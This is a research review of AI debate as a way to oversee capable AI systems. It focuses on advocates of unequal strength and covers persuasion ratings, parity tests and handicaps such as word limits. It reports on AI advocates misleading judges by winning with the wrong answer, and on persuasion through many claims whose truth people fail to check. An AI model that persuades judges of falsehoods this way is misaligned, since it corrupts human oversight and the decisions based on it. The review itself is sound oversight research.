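# Correcting for unequal advocates in AI debate: handicaps, matched ratings and aids for the judge

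## How a stronger advocate can win with the weaker case

AI debate is a method for getting trustworthy answers from AI systems whose work a person cannot easily check. Two advocates, usually AI systems, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides between them. The judge normally knows less about the question than either advocate. Proponents of debate hope this will not matter much, because each advocate gains by exposing the other's errors.

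In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. In their game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

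The judge in this story did not need to know anything about passport offices. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of arguments and replies, and the debate follows a single branch. Irving and colleagues argued that one branch can be evidence about the whole tree if strong players chose it, since a player with a better branch would have taken it. They based the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treated whether that claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

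Now suppose that Bob does not know about expedited passports. Bali is still the better holiday, so Bob still has the better case, but he cannot answer Alice's objection. The judge takes his silence as evidence for the objection and sends the traveller to Alaska. Alice need not have lied, since she may not have known about the expedited service either. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) looks ahead to debaters so skilled, and judges so familiar with their skill, that a failure to refute a position amounts to proof of it. When the advocates are unequal, such a failure is much weaker evidence, because the less skilled one may have missed the refutation.

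Irving and colleagues wrote that debate relies on advocates of roughly equal strength, because an advocate who is too strong may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. They could easily avoid this problem by using the same trained model on both sides.

### Why most experiments leave the problem out

Researchers have mostly followed that advice. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI advocates read a science-fiction story and argue for three rounds over a comprehension question, before a judge who could not see the story. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% for AI judges who saw only the question and the possible answers. The figures for human judges were 88% and 60%. But Khan and colleagues defined judge accuracy as how often the judge is right when two copies of the same model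 debate, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same definition.

The newest experiment with human judges has the same design. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides of debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each advocate had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, but they did not improve when a single expert argued for one answer. This is decent evidence for debate between equals, but it doesn't show what would have happened if one side had used a worse model.

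There are a few exceptions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes debates between OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 before weaker AI judges. Its purpose, though, was to compare debate with a more cooperative procedure, which gave higher accuracy in 10 of 12 conditions. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) is more relevant. In it, four different models debated one another in seven tournaments, each with its own AI judge. Six of the judges produced the same ranking of the four debaters, while the seventh and weakest could not tell them apart. So differences in strength do show up fairly consistently in debate results.

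Two rival companies disputing before a regulator whose software caused a failure would have no reason to use copies of the same model. Each would bring its own model, use as much computing as it thought worthwhile, draw on its own records, and have commercial reasons to keep any advantage. Extra computing alone can make one advocate stronger. Khan and colleagues created advocates of different strength from the same underlying model by generating several versions of each argument and having a second model pick the most persuasive.

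### Three differences that are easily confused

The strength gap is the difference in persuasive ability between the two advocates, whichever side is right. To detect it, an experimenter has to make the advocates swap sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Khan and colleagues did this in a separate tournament between unlike models: each pair argued both ways round, and the advocate that won more than half the time on average counted as the more persuasive. (Win rates of this kind can also feed a persuasion rating, a number that predicts how often one advocate will beat another.)

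Even when two advocates are equally strong, there can be a very large gap in ability between them and the judge, and much of the literature on "weak judges and strong debaters" is about this second gap alone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated models separately as debaters and as judges. On most of their question sets, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. These ratings set the debaters as a group against the judge, so a better debating model improved the arguments for the right answer and the arguments against it, and the result is no reassurance about unequal advocates. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise drew the model that proposed an answer and the model that criticised it from the same source, and varied the judge. The critic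 helped in three of five pairings, those in which it was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims.

Debate depends on the truth advantage, which is how much higher an advocate rates when it argues the correct answer than when it argues the incorrect one. Khan and colleagues found this advantage in their tournament, and it grew as advocates became more persuasive. Their tournament used models from early 2024 and questions whose answers were in a text that both advocates had read. The advantage also appears to shrink as questions get harder. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were right 82.5% of the time on questions where the debating model, given the choice, picked the correct side to defend, and 65.7% of the time on the rest.

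The honest advocate's advantage can disappear. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, describes "unfair questions", on which one side needs a more complex argument than the other. For example, a claim may be true only if every fact on a long list holds. The honest advocate must establish all of them before the debate ends, while the dishonest one only has to avoid helping. Equally strong advocates would still produce wrong verdicts on such questions, so adjusting for strength would not be the right solution.

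A hypothetical example shows how the strength gap and the truth advantage combine. Suppose that a judge hearing two equal advocates is right 70% of the time. A stronger advocate then replaces one of them, and wins 90% of its debates when it has the right answer and 60% when it has the wrong one. The weaker advocate's chance of winning with the right answer drops from 70% to 40%. The judge's overall accuracy falls much less, from 70% to 65%, if each side has the right answer equally often.

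### What bargaining shows

Negotiation provides the best evidence on whether real models differ enough to matter and whether the people on the losing side would notice. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic ran a week-long classified-ads market for 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and each had a budget of $100. AI agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system, with no human intervention.

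Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everybody. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods. Participants did not learn which market was real, or how the four differed, until they had filled in a survey.

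Participants with the better model, Opus, got better prices than those with Haiku. Across items that sold at least twice, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item (p = 0.030) and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less (p = 0.015), each roughly an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same buyer bought the same broken folding bicycle from the same seller for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on prices once the analysis allowed for higher asking prices, so a participant with Haiku could not make up the difference by asking it to bargain harder.

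The participants mostly failed to notice any of this. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 for fairness and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them ranked their Opus results higher while 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. That split is consistent with chance (p = 0.345), but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, so the fairness ratings are firmer evidence. The results also call for caution because the participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models and calls the study a pilot. In addition, the agents chose which deals to pursue, so part of the price effect may come from finding better opportunities.

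Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had earlier found something similar in simulation. They sampled 50 of 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and real estate) and had nine models bargain over them, with each model playing buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. To measure the gap in money, they started with deals in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator in their tests, played both sides, and then replaced it with a weaker model on one side. Weaker buyers paid about 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers took in about 7% to 14% less. These figures are based on average dollar amounts across products that include houses, so the most expensive items dominate them. The models are also old by now.

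Newer work shows that a more capable model is not always better at bargaining. Zhu and colleagues saw results improve steadily with size within one family of models, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistent link between size and performance across the models it tested. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), giving the buyer a more capable model did not necessarily win the buyer more, and tended to produce balanced deals. Models still differ in how well they bargain, however. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) scores how much of the available bargaining range a model keeps when it deals with suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the most, at 0.811, and Kimi K2.6 the least, at 0.596, where accepting the opening quote would score 0.50. A model's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to its strength as an advocate, so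 evaluators have to measure that strength in the contest at hand.

All of this evidence comes from bargaining, which has no judge. Two agents settle on a price that both will accept, and there is usually no correct price, so a seller who gets $65 for a bicycle has not won with the weaker case. The only finding that carries over to debate is that models now on the market can differ in how well they serve the people they represent, and those people may not notice. In a debate, a judge who reads both sides might notice more than a party who sees only the finished deal, and the truth advantage might cancel some of the gap. The bargaining studies don't show either effect, so both need testing in debates.

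### The test for a remedy

A remedy for unequal advocates works if it makes verdicts follow the merits more often. Equal win rates don't show this, because a judge who tossed a coin would also produce them. Testing a remedy requires questions with known answers, advocates who argue both sides of each question, and separate results for the debates in which the stronger advocate argued for the wrong answer.

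The separate results are needed because a remedy can make the judge less accurate when the stronger advocate is arguing for the truth. A strong advocate is often strong because it finds the fact that settles the matter, and a rule that weakens it may keep that fact from the judge. In the invented example, the judge was right 90% of the time when the stronger advocate had the truth and 40% when the weaker one did. A remedy that changed those figures to 80% and 60% would lower accuracy in the first kind of debate but raise overall accuracy from 65% to 70%. A cruder remedy that changed both to 50% would make the advocates exactly equal, but the judge would do no better than by guessing.

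## Rating the advocates and certifying that they match

The most direct remedy is to measure the strength gap before the debate and proceed only if it is small. A tester runs practice debates between the two advocates, estimates how often each wins, and issues a parity certificate if their persuasive abilities differ by less than a stated tolerance. Two copies of the same model with the same documents and amount of compute match without testing, so a certificate is useful mainly when the parties insist on bringing their own advocates.

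Several teams have run tournaments between unequal AI debaters, so most of the methods needed already exist. Those teams were studying whether debate leads judges to the truth, and none of them tried to certify that two debaters were evenly matched. The test for a match comes from ordinary statistics and has no track record in AI debate.

### Running the practice debates

The tester first needs questions that resemble the coming dispute, have answers the tester knows, and offer a wrong answer that a competent advocate can defend. Khan and colleagues kept a question from their reading test only if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds did. They paired the right answer with the wrong one that readers had marked as the most tempting. This mattered because their models often conceded when they had to defend something plainly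 false. A debate in which one side concedes makes the judge look accurate and doesn't show which advocate is stronger.

The tester next chooses a judge, ideally the person or model that will decide the real dispute, since an advocate that persuades one judge may fail with another. If that judge is unavailable, the tester should find the closest substitute.

The advocates then debate every question twice, switching sides so that each argues for the easier answer once. The tester also has to remove advantages unrelated to the quality of the argument. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges tended to prefer the answer in a particular position, so their judges saw each debate twice, with the answers in both orders. Ratings also rose with word count when the researchers told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and for the main tournament they accepted only arguments of 70 to 150 words. The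 tester must control for speaking order too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate in turns before an AI judge, and the second speaker won far more often than chance would allow in all but one of the pairings.

These debates are enough for two advocates, but a tester who keeps a register of many needs a method that takes fewer matches than playing everyone against everyone. Khan and colleagues used a Swiss tournament, a format familiar from chess. The organiser lists the debaters by expected strength, pairs each with the nearest one on the list that it has not yet met, re-sorts the list by wins, and repeats. Twenty debaters played 40 matches in four rounds, where a round robin would have taken 190.

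### Turning wins into ratings

To convert the results into persuasion ratings, Khan and colleagues used the Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players. It links ratings to win rates by a formula:

A's expected win rate against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

An advocate's expected win rate depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Advocates with equal ratings should each win half of their debates against each other. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%.

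To fit the ratings, a computer program sets one advocate's rating at zero and gives the others provisional ratings. It then repeatedly adjusts the provisional ratings to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the win rates the formula predicts and the actual win rates. Khan and colleagues estimated the ratings' uncertainty with 1,000 bootstrap runs, each of which repeated the fit on a random resample of the results. They also tried another rating system, TrueSkill, and got the same rankings.

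A single rating of this kind mixes two abilities, because an advocate may be excellent with the truth on its side and poor without it. Khan and colleagues separated them by treating each advocate as two players with two ratings, one for the debates in which it argues the correct answer and one for the rest:

A's expected win rate with the correct answer = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's incorrect-side rating − A's correct-side rating) / 400))

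The truth advantage is an advocate's correct-side rating minus its incorrect-side rating. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, whereas anyone can fit the single aggregate rating without knowing which side was right.

### What the tournaments found

Khan and colleagues built their twenty debaters from four language models, varying how many drafts each debater chose from (up to 32) and whether it revised its argument after criticism. Each match covered 291 questions, each debated twice with the sides swapped, for a total of about 23,000 debates. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo judged them. In this tournament, the truth advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge was right more often when the debaters were highly rated.

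This is encouraging for debate, but the evidence for the trend is weaker than it seems. The twenty versions came from only four models, so they don't count as twenty independent cases, and all of the questions were about stories the debaters could quote from.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the exercise on a wider range of questions, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They had five debaters write opening arguments only, sampled 512 pairings, and used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. All five debaters again had a truth advantage, but it did not clearly grow with their rating. The advantage seemed to rise slightly with rating on questions where the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and there was less of a pattern on the other questions. The debaters also differed less from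 one another on those other questions, perhaps because the judge could rely more on its own knowledge and less on their arguments.

Five debaters make ten possible match-ups, so 512 pairings allow only about 50 debates for each, and a modest trend could have gone undetected. Even so, anyone running a debate without a shared source text cannot assume that the truth advantage will grow as advocates improve. Both teams also point out that their models had been trained to be honest, which may have made them reluctant to argue hard for the wrong answer. If so, part of the measured truth advantage comes from that reluctance, and a company could remove that part by supplying an advocate that isn't reluctant.

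The tournament by Carro and colleagues used somewhat newer models and 145 questions of opinion and morality. These questions have no agreed answers, so the tournament could not measure the advantage of arguing for the truth. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a rating of 12.9, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were below zero. By the Elo formula, o3 should beat Claude Sonnet 4 in 64% of debates and GPT-4o in more than 65%. The results of all six pairings differed significantly from an even split. Newer models have replaced all four, but the result suggests that two well-known models on the market will probably fail a parity test.

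### What a gap costs the judge

The formula also allows a rough estimate of how a gap between advocates affects verdicts. In this invented example, every advocate has a truth advantage of 200 points. When two equal advocates meet, the one with the correct answer leads by 200 points, and the judge is right 76% of the time. If one advocate is 200 points stronger than the other on either side of a question, it leads by 400 points when it has the correct answer. When it has the incorrect answer, its extra strength cancels the other side's truth advantage, and the judge is right half the time.

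| Strength gap (points) | Judge right when the stronger advocate has the correct answer | Judge right when the weaker advocate has it | Judge right overall, with sides assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 100 | 85% | 64% | 74.5% |
| 200 | 91% | 50% | 70.5% |
| 400 | 97% | 24% | 60.5% |

Overall accuracy falls slowly at first as the rating gap grows, because the stronger advocate's extra wins when it is right nearly offset its extra wins when it is wrong. A gap of 100 points lowers the judge's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. However, this holds only if the stronger advocate is as likely to be right as wrong, and a company that knows its case is weak has the most reason to pay for a better advocate. If the stronger advocate is always wrong, the judge's accuracy falls to 64% with a gap of 100 points and to 24% with a gap of 400.

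The example assumes that the truth advantage stays at 200 points however strong the advocate is. If it grows with strength, as in the tournament by Khan and colleagues, the damage is smaller. Suppose the stronger advocate's truth advantage is 300 points and the weaker one's is 200. The formula then uses their average, 250. At a gap of 400 points, the judge is right 64% of the time if sides are assigned at random and 30% if the stronger advocate always argues for the wrong answer, which is a few points better than the very bad result in the example.

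A tester who relies on aggregate ratings can underestimate the gap between advocates. At a gap of 200 points, the stronger advocate wins 91% of its debates with the correct answer and 50% with the incorrect one, an average of 70.5%. The Elo formula converts that average to a gap of only about 150 points. Separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers give the true gap, so a tester should use them whenever the questions have known answers.

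### How many debates a certificate needs

Failing to find a significant difference between two advocates doesn't show that they match. In a test of ten debates, an advocate with a true win rate of 76% will show a significant lead only about a quarter of the time. To certify a match, the tester needs an equivalence test, which assumes the advocates are mismatched unless the data show otherwise. The tester first chooses a range of win rates that count as even, say 45% to 55%, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the actual win rate and certifies the pair only if the whole interval lies inside that range. A pair whose true win rate is at the edge of the range or outside it then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

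The people running the debate should set the band according to how much accuracy they are willing to lose. In the invented example, an advocate that wins 55% of debates is about 48 points stronger than its opponent. The judge would be right 76% of the time if the advocates were perfectly matched. With the 48-point gap, that falls to 75.6% if sides are assigned at random, and to 70.6% if the stronger advocate always argues for the wrong answer. That seems tolerable for most purposes.

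Now for the cost. Suppose that the two advocates really are even and that the tester wants an 80% chance of being able to certify them. The number of debates needed is:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

Here 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false certificate, 1.282 from the 80% chance of a deserved one, 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss, and 0.05 is the distance from an even split to the edge of the band. Because the formula squares that distance, a band of 40% to 60% needs about 215 debates, while one of 47.5% to 52.5% needs over 3,400. Nearly even pairs also need more debates than exactly even ones. If one advocate truly wins 52% of the time, 860 debates give only a 54% chance of a certificate, and raising the chance to 80% takes about 1,700.

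This much judging is feasible with an AI judge but prohibitive with people. In the test phase of their main human experiment, Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgements from 21 trained judges over four weeks. Certifying one pair of advocates on one kind of question would take nearly as much work.

The figure of 860 treats each debate as an independent coin toss, which is not quite right. Exchanging sides removes some of the randomness, because each advocate can expect to win more often when arguing for the right answer and less often when arguing for the wrong one. In the invented example, this reduces the requirement to about 625. But questions about the same document partly repeat one another. Khan and colleagues allowed up to five questions per story, and a tester who does the same should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole documents, which will usually make it wider.

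Repeated testing also produces false certificates, even when nobody intends to cheat. If a pair is exactly at the edge of the band and the tester reruns the whole test after each failure, the chance of a pass within ten attempts is about 40%.

A judge who pays little attention to the advocates will make any two of them look equal. Carro and colleagues had each question argued many times, by different pairs and with the sides exchanged, and found that their AI judge chose the same answer in about 85% of the verdicts on a given question. They suspect that the judge's prior opinions largely decided the outcome. When a judge picks the same answer whoever defends it, exchanging sides gives each advocate one win and one loss, whatever their ability. For example, if a judge had a fixed opinion on 85% of the questions and a much stronger advocate won 80% of the debates on the rest, that advocate's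 overall win rate would be 54.5%, which is inside the band.

The remedy is to include a control in which one of the advocates debates a copy of itself that the tester has weakened, for example by making the copy submit its first draft instead of the best of sixteen. If the judge's verdicts on the test questions don't show which of those two is stronger, a pass is no evidence that the original advocates match.

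### Does the rating carry over to other contests?

A certificate is useful only if an advocate that was persuasive during practice will be about as persuasive in the real dispute. The widest evidence comes from tests of single persuaders. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models, from Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The tasks varied widely. In one, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for money, and in a third, it rewrites a text to make it more persuasive.

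Seven models came first on the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1, which came first on two, was last on another. The researchers compared rankings with a correlation that is 1 when two tests order the models identically and 0 when there is no relation. The average over the eight tests that gave reliable results was 0.25. Noise can't explain much of the disagreement, because correcting for it raised the average only to 0.29. Most of the agreement came from the smallest models, which usually ranked near the bottom. Among the five most capable models, the average correlation was 0.00. Five is a small number, but these are the models that companies would be likely to use in a serious dispute.

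Refusals explain some of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refused attempts as zero, and when they excluded refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game that involved tricking another model into saying a codeword. Other refusals were harder to detect. Asked to write misleading evidence for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. The paragraphs that did support the claim succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

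Refusals are a serious problem for parity tests. An advocate that declines to defend some wrong answers will lose those practice debates and get a low rating, but it may be strong in a dispute where nothing prompts it to refuse. Two advocates could get matching ratings because one argues less well and the other refuses more often. The tester should therefore count refusals and concessions separately, and calculate the win rate with and without those debates.

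It is unclear how far these findings apply to debate. The comparison left out tournaments in which models compete, because a model's score there depends on its opponents, and it used one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the audience in every test that needed one. Debate resembles the tests of open argument more than the tests of manipulation. Results on the five tests of open argument agreed fairly well with one another (0.56), while results on the three tests of manipulation hardly agreed at all (0.03). With so few tests, though, this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of groupings they had tried.

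The least reliable of the nine tests was a kind of debate, in which the model had to persuade two others of a wrong answer. Dementaviciute and colleagues attribute much of this unreliability to their limit of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, per message. When they regenerated the answers without the limit, the test became more reliable, and the new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one (0.21). The length limit therefore seems to have changed which models were strongest.

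### Judges, subjects and prior beliefs

Ratings also depend on the judge. When Khan and colleagues reran their tournament with two other AI judges, some debaters changed rank. Better judges spread the ratings over a wider range, so a pair that matches under a weak judge may not match under a strong one. Human judges may also rate debaters differently from AI judges. With AI judges, a version of Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 had −60, which implies that Claude would win 69% of debates between them. When human judges assessed each model separately, in debates between two copies and in one-sided presentations, the results for the two were very similar. This evidence is indirect because the human judges never saw the two models debate each other, but it is a good reason not to use an AI judge's certificate for a dispute that people will decide.

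A judge may also favour an advocate made by the same company. Kenton and colleagues found that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and speculated that the judges preferred arguments from their own family of models. Khan and colleagues looked for such favouritism and saw no clear sign of it. Since the evidence is mixed and the precaution is easy to take, a tester should use a judge from a company that supplies neither advocate.

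Advocates with matched ratings can still be unequal in a particular debate because of their prior beliefs. Before their tournament, Carro and colleagues asked each model every question five times and again in different words, and kept only the questions on which all of the models answered consistently. They treated those answers as the models' prior beliefs. All four models rated higher when they argued for the answer they had given than when they argued against it, and the difference was largest for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Exchanging sides over many questions averages this effect out of the ratings, but in a real dispute each advocate argues only one side of one question. If both models favour the same answer, the advocate defending it has an advantage that can't be seen in their certified ratings. This helps the judge when the shared belief is correct, but when it is a common misconception,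 even perfectly matched advocates will tend to confirm it.

The same experiment suggests that scoring written arguments one at a time would be a misleading substitute for debates, though it might save money. When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, although models won fewer debates when arguing against their beliefs.

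### When a certificate expires

A model's persuasiveness can change quickly while its name and size stay the same. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small version of Llama by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its message moved another model towards the desired opinion. Afterwards it was about as persuasive in their tests as much larger models, and the improvement carried over to listeners it had not trained with. The model had no opponent, so the size of the effect in debate is unknown. Still, it would be rash to assume that a model's rating still holds after retraining.

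Smaller changes also matter, such as how many drafts an advocate chooses from. Khan and colleagues also found that rewording a small part of a single persuader's instructions caused it to concede on an extra 3% of the questions. A certificate should therefore cover the whole system, including the instructions, tools and number of drafts, and should lapse when any part of the system or the judge changes. A quick check is a poor substitute for a new test, because 100 debates would miss a shift from an even split to a 60% win rate about half of the time.

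### What a certificate should contain

The following invented certificate includes the details that a reader would need in order to rely on it:

> Advocate A (version of 1 September) and advocate B (version of 12 August) debated each of 500 questions about software failures twice, exchanging sides. The annex lists the instructions, documents, tools and number of drafts they used. Each debate had three simultaneous turns of at most 150 words. Judge model C, which neither supplier made, read every debate with the answers in both orders. A won 51% of the 1,000 debates (90% interval 48.4% to 53.6%; tolerance 45% to 55%). C was right in 74% of the debates in which A had the correct answer and in 72% of those in which B had it. A refused or conceded in 1% of debates and B in 2%; leaving these out does not change the result. In the control, A beat a weakened copy of itself in 68% of debates. This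 was the pair's first test. The certificate lapses after three months, or sooner if anyone changes A, B, C or the annex.

The two accuracy figures matter as much as the win rate. Together they correspond to a truth advantage of about 170 points. If both had been close to 50%, the advocates would still have matched, but there would have been little point in holding the debate.

Even a certificate this detailed describes average performance on a class of questions, so it can't account for what each side knows about the particular case. If A's supplier has the logs of the software failure and B's supplier has never seen them, B is at a large disadvantage. The annex should therefore list the documents available to each side in the real dispute as well as in the practice debates.

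No experiment described here has compared verdicts from matched and unmatched pairs on the same questions, so the benefit of certification is still an estimate from the Elo formula. The formula suggests that small gaps do little harm when either side is equally likely to be right, so a rough test with a wide band is enough in that case. It also suggests that the full test is justified when the side with the weaker case can choose the stronger advocate. If a pair fails the full test, the tester can still use the measured gap to set a handicap or can disclose the gap to the judge.

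## Handicapping the stronger advocate

If a test shows that two advocates are unequal in strength, the organisers can still hold the debate by handicapping the stronger one to cancel its advantage. They can limit what it does, for example by capping the length of its arguments, or lower its score at the end.

No published experiment seems to have handicapped one of two unequal AI debaters and checked whether the judge became more accurate. The closest evidence comes from studies in which AI and human persuaders talked to people separately, and much of the rest comes from economists' models of trials and election campaigns.

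### What the organisers can limit

The simplest handicap is a word limit. In tests by Khan and colleagues, longer arguments raised ratings, and AI judges tended to prefer them even when they were of lower quality. A limit therefore removes an advantage that is partly unrelated to the arguments' merits, and it is easy to enforce. However, stronger debaters in those tests quoted the source text more often and at greater length, so a tight limit could leave no room for quotations that the judge needs. Organisers could avoid this by not counting quotations that a program has checked against the source.

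A limit on response time makes sense when one side is human or when the judge follows the exchange live. It has little effect between two AI advocates who submit written turns, because they can write an argument in seconds and delaying its delivery to the judge doesn't weaken it.

Organisers can handicap an advocate more finely by limiting its drafts. If it writes 16 versions of each argument and submits the best, they can hold it to eight, four or one, and the judge still reads complete arguments. In tests by Khan and colleagues, debaters became more persuasive with more drafts, but GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after 16, so cutting the limit from 32 to 16 might change nothing. However, the version with 32 drafts also used a setting that made the drafts more varied, which may have hidden a gain. Even a limit of one draft may leave an advocate well ahead, because persuasiveness depended most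 on the underlying model.

A limit on drafts also has to cover every other call to the model. One debater in the tournament used four drafts and eight critiques, which took as many calls as sixteen plain drafts. Discarded drafts don't appear in the transcript, so to enforce the limit the organisers would have to run the advocate themselves or monitor its computing.

Replacing the stronger side's model with a weaker one is the least precise handicap, because it changes strength in large steps. It also makes the advocate worse at finding facts as well as presenting them. Taking away its documents or search tools is worse, because the judge loses whatever only that side could have found. Giving the weaker side extra turns avoids this loss, but it helps only if that side has more to say.

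### An AI held to human speed

Limits on length and speed can remove a stronger advocate's large lead. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked paid online participants to rate their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a human or AI persuader. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

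The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, each did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, still moved opinion 6.0 percentage points more than the debaters did.

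The researchers then tried to close this gap by strengthening the humans and weakening the AI. To improve the humans, they gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. The AI's lead shrank to 4.1 points. But the debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.20), so part of the narrowing seems to come from the AI scoring slightly lower in the second study.

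To weaken the AI, the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, whereas the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The restricted version had targets of 51 words and 92 seconds, and averaged 55 words. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

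The likely reason is that the restricted AI made fewer claims, about 12 per conversation compared with 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These results are a good argument for a cap, because they suggest that making more claims persuades people whether or not the claims are true. The researchers imposed both limits at once, so the effect of each is less clear.

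The tie is also inexact, since the interval allows for a lead of up to 1.6 points on either side, more than a third of the original gap. The restricted AI had longer conversations, averaging 6.4 turns to the coached debaters' 4.7. Multiplying turns by words per reply gives about 350 words per conversation for the AI and 280 for the debaters. A cap on total words might have left the AI slightly behind.

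A debate differs from these conversations in several ways. Each persuader spoke to a participant alone, so nobody was there to contradict a false claim. A cap in a debate would also leave less space for rebuttals, which might help a dishonest advocate. The researchers could aim for human speed because one side was human, but there is no such natural target when both advocates are AIs. Above all, the study measured changes of opinion on policy questions that have no agreed answer, so although it shows that a handicap can equalise persuasion, it can't show that people reached better conclusions as a result.

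### Calibrating a limit

Nobody can tell in advance what word limit would make two particular advocates equal, so the tester has to impose one, replay the practice debates, re-rate the advocates, and repeat with a different limit until they match.

Suppose advocate A wins 70% of its practice debates against B when both may write 150 words per turn. The tester cuts A's limit to 75 words, and A wins 58%. At 50 words A wins 45%, so the tester chooses 60. Rough trials are enough here, and 200 debates at each limit give the win rate to within about seven points. The final setting needs a full equivalence test on new questions, because the tester chose it for seeming even, which may be partly luck.

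AI models don't follow instructions about length exactly. When Khan and colleagues asked for a set number of words, Claude sometimes overshot by 70. Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by giving each model a new target every day:

next target = (desired average − share of messages collected × average length so far) / (1 − share of messages collected)

For example, if a model should average 51 words but has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. This formula corrects the average over a whole experiment, but it doesn't help in a single dispute, where one long reply could decide the outcome. In a single dispute, the organisers should reject any argument over the limit and ask for another.

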